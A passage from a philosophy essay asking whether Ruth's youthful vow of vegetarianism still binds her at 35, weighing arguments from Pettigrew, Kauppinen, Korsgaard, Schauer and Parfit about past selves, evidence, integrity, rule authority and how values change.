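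Ruth's case is different because she gave up bacon for the sake of pigs, not for her future self. At 35 she may have a little more money and a healthier heart as a result, but she owes her younger self little for that. She would not owe more if her younger self had abstained in order to create an obligation. Pettigrew would call that an investment rather than a sacrifice, and he denies that it creates this kind of claim.

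In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen doubts that talk of separate selves can support such debts. He is criticising a similar argument by Dale Dorsey, who thinks that someone who counts on her future self to finish a sweater should show her past self's projects the same respect. Kauppinen replies that if the selves are distinct, a woman who ignores her past self is not failing in a duty to herself, and that if they are one person, she is only deciding what to make of her own past.

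He does think people have a reason to care about their past, because what they do now can make their earlier efforts more or less worthwhile. In one of his examples, a scientist has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a company's cattle feed. If she takes a job with the company, it will quickly reverse what she achieved, so she has a reason to refuse that another scientist would not have.

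But eating a steak at 35 would not undo anything Ruth has achieved. Any animals she spared by abstaining between 22 and 34 would still have been spared. She would be more like the scientist if she had spent those years persuading the canteen to stop serving beef and was now voting to bring it back.

### Whether the younger self knew better

Ruth's old decision could matter as evidence about what she ought to do, the way a friend's advice does. Perhaps at 22 she had just visited a slaughterhouse, and by 35 she has forgotten everything about it except that it appalled her. In that case, her younger self had information that she now lacks.

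The older self is usually better informed. She remembers most of what she knew at 22 and has learned more since, so she has normally already taken her old evidence into account. Her old opinion deserves separate weight only if she has lost the evidence behind it or has reason to distrust her present judgement.

Suppose that Ruth is trying to work out whether the suffering of pigs matters enough to justify the rule, and starts with no view either way. At 22 she had a 70 per cent chance of getting such questions right. At 35 she is tired and likes steak, so her chance is only 60 per cent. Her two judgements disagree. If they are independent, the odds that her younger self was right are

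(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.56,

or a probability of about 61 per cent. If she were as reliable at 35 as she was at 22, the probability would be 50 per cent, and her old judgement would only cancel out the new one.

This calculation assumes there is a fact for her to be right about. If nothing matters to Ruth except what she happens to care about, her feelings at 22 are evidence only of how she felt then.

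It also assumes that Ruth has made a second judgement, when she may only have stopped caring. She may still believe that it is bad for a pig to suffer, just as someone can believe that a famine is terrible without feeling anything about it. If so, she has only one judgement, and it supports the rule. But then her reason not to eat the steak is the suffering of pigs, which is an equally strong reason for the man at the next table, who has never had a rule. Her decision at 22 can remind her of that reason, but it does not give her another.

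### Integrity

Christine Korsgaard gives a person's commitments a larger role. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that obligations come from practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as mother, citizen or friend. On this view, a doctor who betrays a patient acts against an identity that makes her life worth living in her own eyes. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard adds that people make themselves into agents by acting on principles they can share with their past and future selves. Someone who changed course with every new wish would be moved by a series of impulses rather than choosing what to do.

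If being a vegetarian was one of Ruth's practical identities, her reason not to eat a steak at 22 was harder to set aside than a preference. But Korsgaard accepts that people can lose or give up particular identities. A woman who leaves a religious order and stops valuing herself as a nun is no longer bound by the order's rules in this way. Ruth at 35 no longer values herself as a protector of animals. She may still need some principles to be an agent, but vegetarianism doesn't have to be one of them.

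Korsgaard, who also discusses the nobleman, faults the young man as well as the old one. In her view, the young man treats his future self as an opponent to outwit, when he should look for reasons they could both share. By this standard, a 22-year-old who tries to outwit her older self has already given up the unity that was supposed to make the rule binding.

Adams offers a gentler version of the same idea. He treats his whole life as a project, which allows him to marry, take out a thirty-year mortgage or begin a piece of scholarship that will take twenty years. He also cares whether his life is consistent as a whole, a concern much like Bratman's for governing one's life over time. Ruth could share this concern, and it would give her a present reason to hesitate before giving up something she has done for thirteen years. But Adams's project includes the hope that he will grow and change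 in ways he can't foresee. A life in which a woman cares about pigs in her twenties and about something else in her forties need not be inconsistent.

Ruth cannot rely on Adams's comparison with a vow either. The nobleman's wife has a reason to refuse because she still cares about the old ideals. Ruth is more like the nobleman, who no longer holds them.

### Whether the rule itself has authority

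In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that rule-makers can have good reason to demand obedience, and even to punish disobedience, when the person who disobeys has good reason to do so. He calls this the asymmetry of authority. Any general rule sometimes gives the wrong result. A ban on vehicles in a park, for example, may keep out an ambulance. Rule-makers may still want everyone to follow the rule every time, even people who disagree with it, because they expect many of those who claim to have found an exception to be mistaken. But when someone correctly sees that the rule gives the wrong result, its purpose gives them no reason to follow it.

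Ruth makes her rule at one age and follows it at another. Suppose that at 22 she expects to think of 100 excuses for eating meat over the years. Thirty will be good ones, such as a leftover steak about to go in the bin, and 70 will be self-deception. If a good exception gains her one point and a bad one loses her one point, relying on her judgement will leave her 40 points worse off than never making an exception. She should therefore want her older self to refuse every time.

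Now Ruth's friend is scraping half a steak into the bin. If Ruth can't tell whether this is one of the 30 good excuses, she should refuse the steak, because it probably isn't. That is a reason to distrust her judgement, so it belongs with the argument from evidence. If she can plainly see that no animal will be worse off, her worry about self-deception no longer applies, and she would gain nothing by refusing.

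The asymmetry is greater when her values have changed. Schauer's follower still wants what the rule is for and sees that the rule fails to achieve it this time, whereas Ruth at 35 no longer wants what her rule is for. Even if the rule were right about animals in every case, that would not matter to her. So Ruth at 22 can be right to want her rule obeyed for life, and Ruth at 35 can see no reason in that wish to obey it, without either of them reasoning badly. The younger Ruth might therefore turn to a commitment device, which gives the older one a different reason to comply.

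If Ruth's rule at 22 was "no meat, even if I stop caring", the added clause would not bind her later self. Parfit describes a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he later tells them to ignore that order and retreat, they should retreat. The first order gets its force from the general's authority, and he still has that authority when he gives the second. Ruth likewise had the authority at 22 to decide what she would eat, and she still has it when her values change.

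### The case for fickleness

Some philosophers think that only what a person values now can give her a reason to act. Richard Brandt said that we would think it strange if someone decided what to do for himself partly by asking what he had wanted ten years earlier. Parfit wanted to be a poet when he was young, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, and few people would say that he still had a reason to write poems.

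Anyone who thinks Ruth's decision at 22 binds her at 35 also has to explain why her earlier decisions don't. At nine she may have resolved just as solemnly never to eat another vegetable, and if earlier rules had authority over later selves, that one would still have bound her at 22. If the later decision has more authority because she knew more at 22 than at nine, then her judgment at 35 has more authority still, because she knows more now.

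The argument is stronger when the old values were bad. Imagine a man who decides at 22 never to hire foreigners. Over the next ten years he works alongside several, and his hostility fades without his ever thinking it through. Nobody would tell him that he owed it to his younger self to keep discriminating. Someone who thinks earlier rules bind could reply that only good ones do, but then the reason to follow a rule comes from its being good, and the man would have that reason even if he had never adopted the rule.

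People learn what they value partly by trying things, so it helps to be free to change one's mind. At 22, Ruth has tried very few things. If every rule bound her for life, she would be wise to adopt hardly any. She can try living without meat, or giving away a tenth of her income, because she knows she can stop. A young person who has to be certain first may never begin, so animals and charities could lose out too.

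The case of Sartre's young man, who would achieve nothing if he kept switching, is a weak objection to this, because Ruth's present wants give her good reason to stick to most of her plans.

A better objection is that present values are too narrow a basis for reasons. A 20-year-old smoker who doesn't care what happens to him at 70 still seems to have a reason to stop. If so, a person can have reasons that don't depend on what she cares about today. But this objection supports future selves' claims more than past selves'. The smoker will be there at 70 to feel the pain, while Ruth at 22 will never taste the steak her older self orders or know about it. The objection also allows that the suffering of pigs might give Ruth a reason even though she doesn't care about it, but it doesn't follow that her old rule gives her one.

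The case for fickleness is therefore strong against the authority of past decisions, and weaker as a general theory of reasons.

### How the values changed

So far it has not mattered why Ruth stopped caring. She might have read philosophy and concluded that she had overrated the suffering of pigs. Two years of broken nights with a baby might have left her too exhausted to sympathize with them. She might have gone along with colleagues who laughed at vegetarians, or stopped thinking about where steak comes from because she wanted so much to eat it.

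Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that changes in values can come from outside forces, from within or from nothing in particular. Whether the cause was relevant to what was at stake is a better test of whether to trust a change than whether it came from within. A friend's good argument about whether pigs suffer comes from outside Ruth but is relevant to whether she should care about them, whereas exhaustion comes from within her and is not relevant.

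Some apparent changes of value may not be real changes. Pettigrew imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. Pettigrew suggests that Bill still has his old values, and that fear is interfering with his ability to act on them. Brenda, also an atheist, comes to believe in God after standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day on a trip to Rome. On her way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she too asks for a priest. Most people would think Brenda's request expresses what she now values, but be less sure about Bill's. An exhausted Ruth may be like Bill. If she would care again after a month of proper sleep, she has a reason of her own not to give up the rule this month.

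Kauppinen thinks the cause of a change in values can matter even when the change is real. Suppose a man is about to make a breakthrough in solar power when a cult converts him, and he now wants to fill a lake with rubbish. Kauppinen thinks it would be better for him to finish the work on solar power, because he abandoned it for a bad reason. If the man had grown up in the cult and then left it to work on solar power, he would have no such reason to finish filling the lake. In both versions he should choose the work on solar power, so most of the difference comes from the worth of the two projects.

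If a new attitude has a bad cause, that is a good reason to doubt it, but it does not show that the old attitude was right. Ruth at 22 may have started caring about pigs because she admired her vegetarian housemates, and her admiration has no more to do with whether pigs matter than her colleagues' jokes do. If she discounts her indifference because of where it came from, she should examine her former concern in the same way.

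Ruth can do this without treating either self's view as final. She could wait until she is rested, spend time away from the colleagues, and reread what persuaded her at 22. If her concern comes back, she can keep the rule for her original reason. If she still believes pigs matter but can't feel it, she has the same reason to avoid meat as anyone else who believes it, and her old rule may be a convenient way to act on it. If by then she neither feels nor believes it, she has fairly considered her younger self's view and can decide about the steak as if she had never made the rule.
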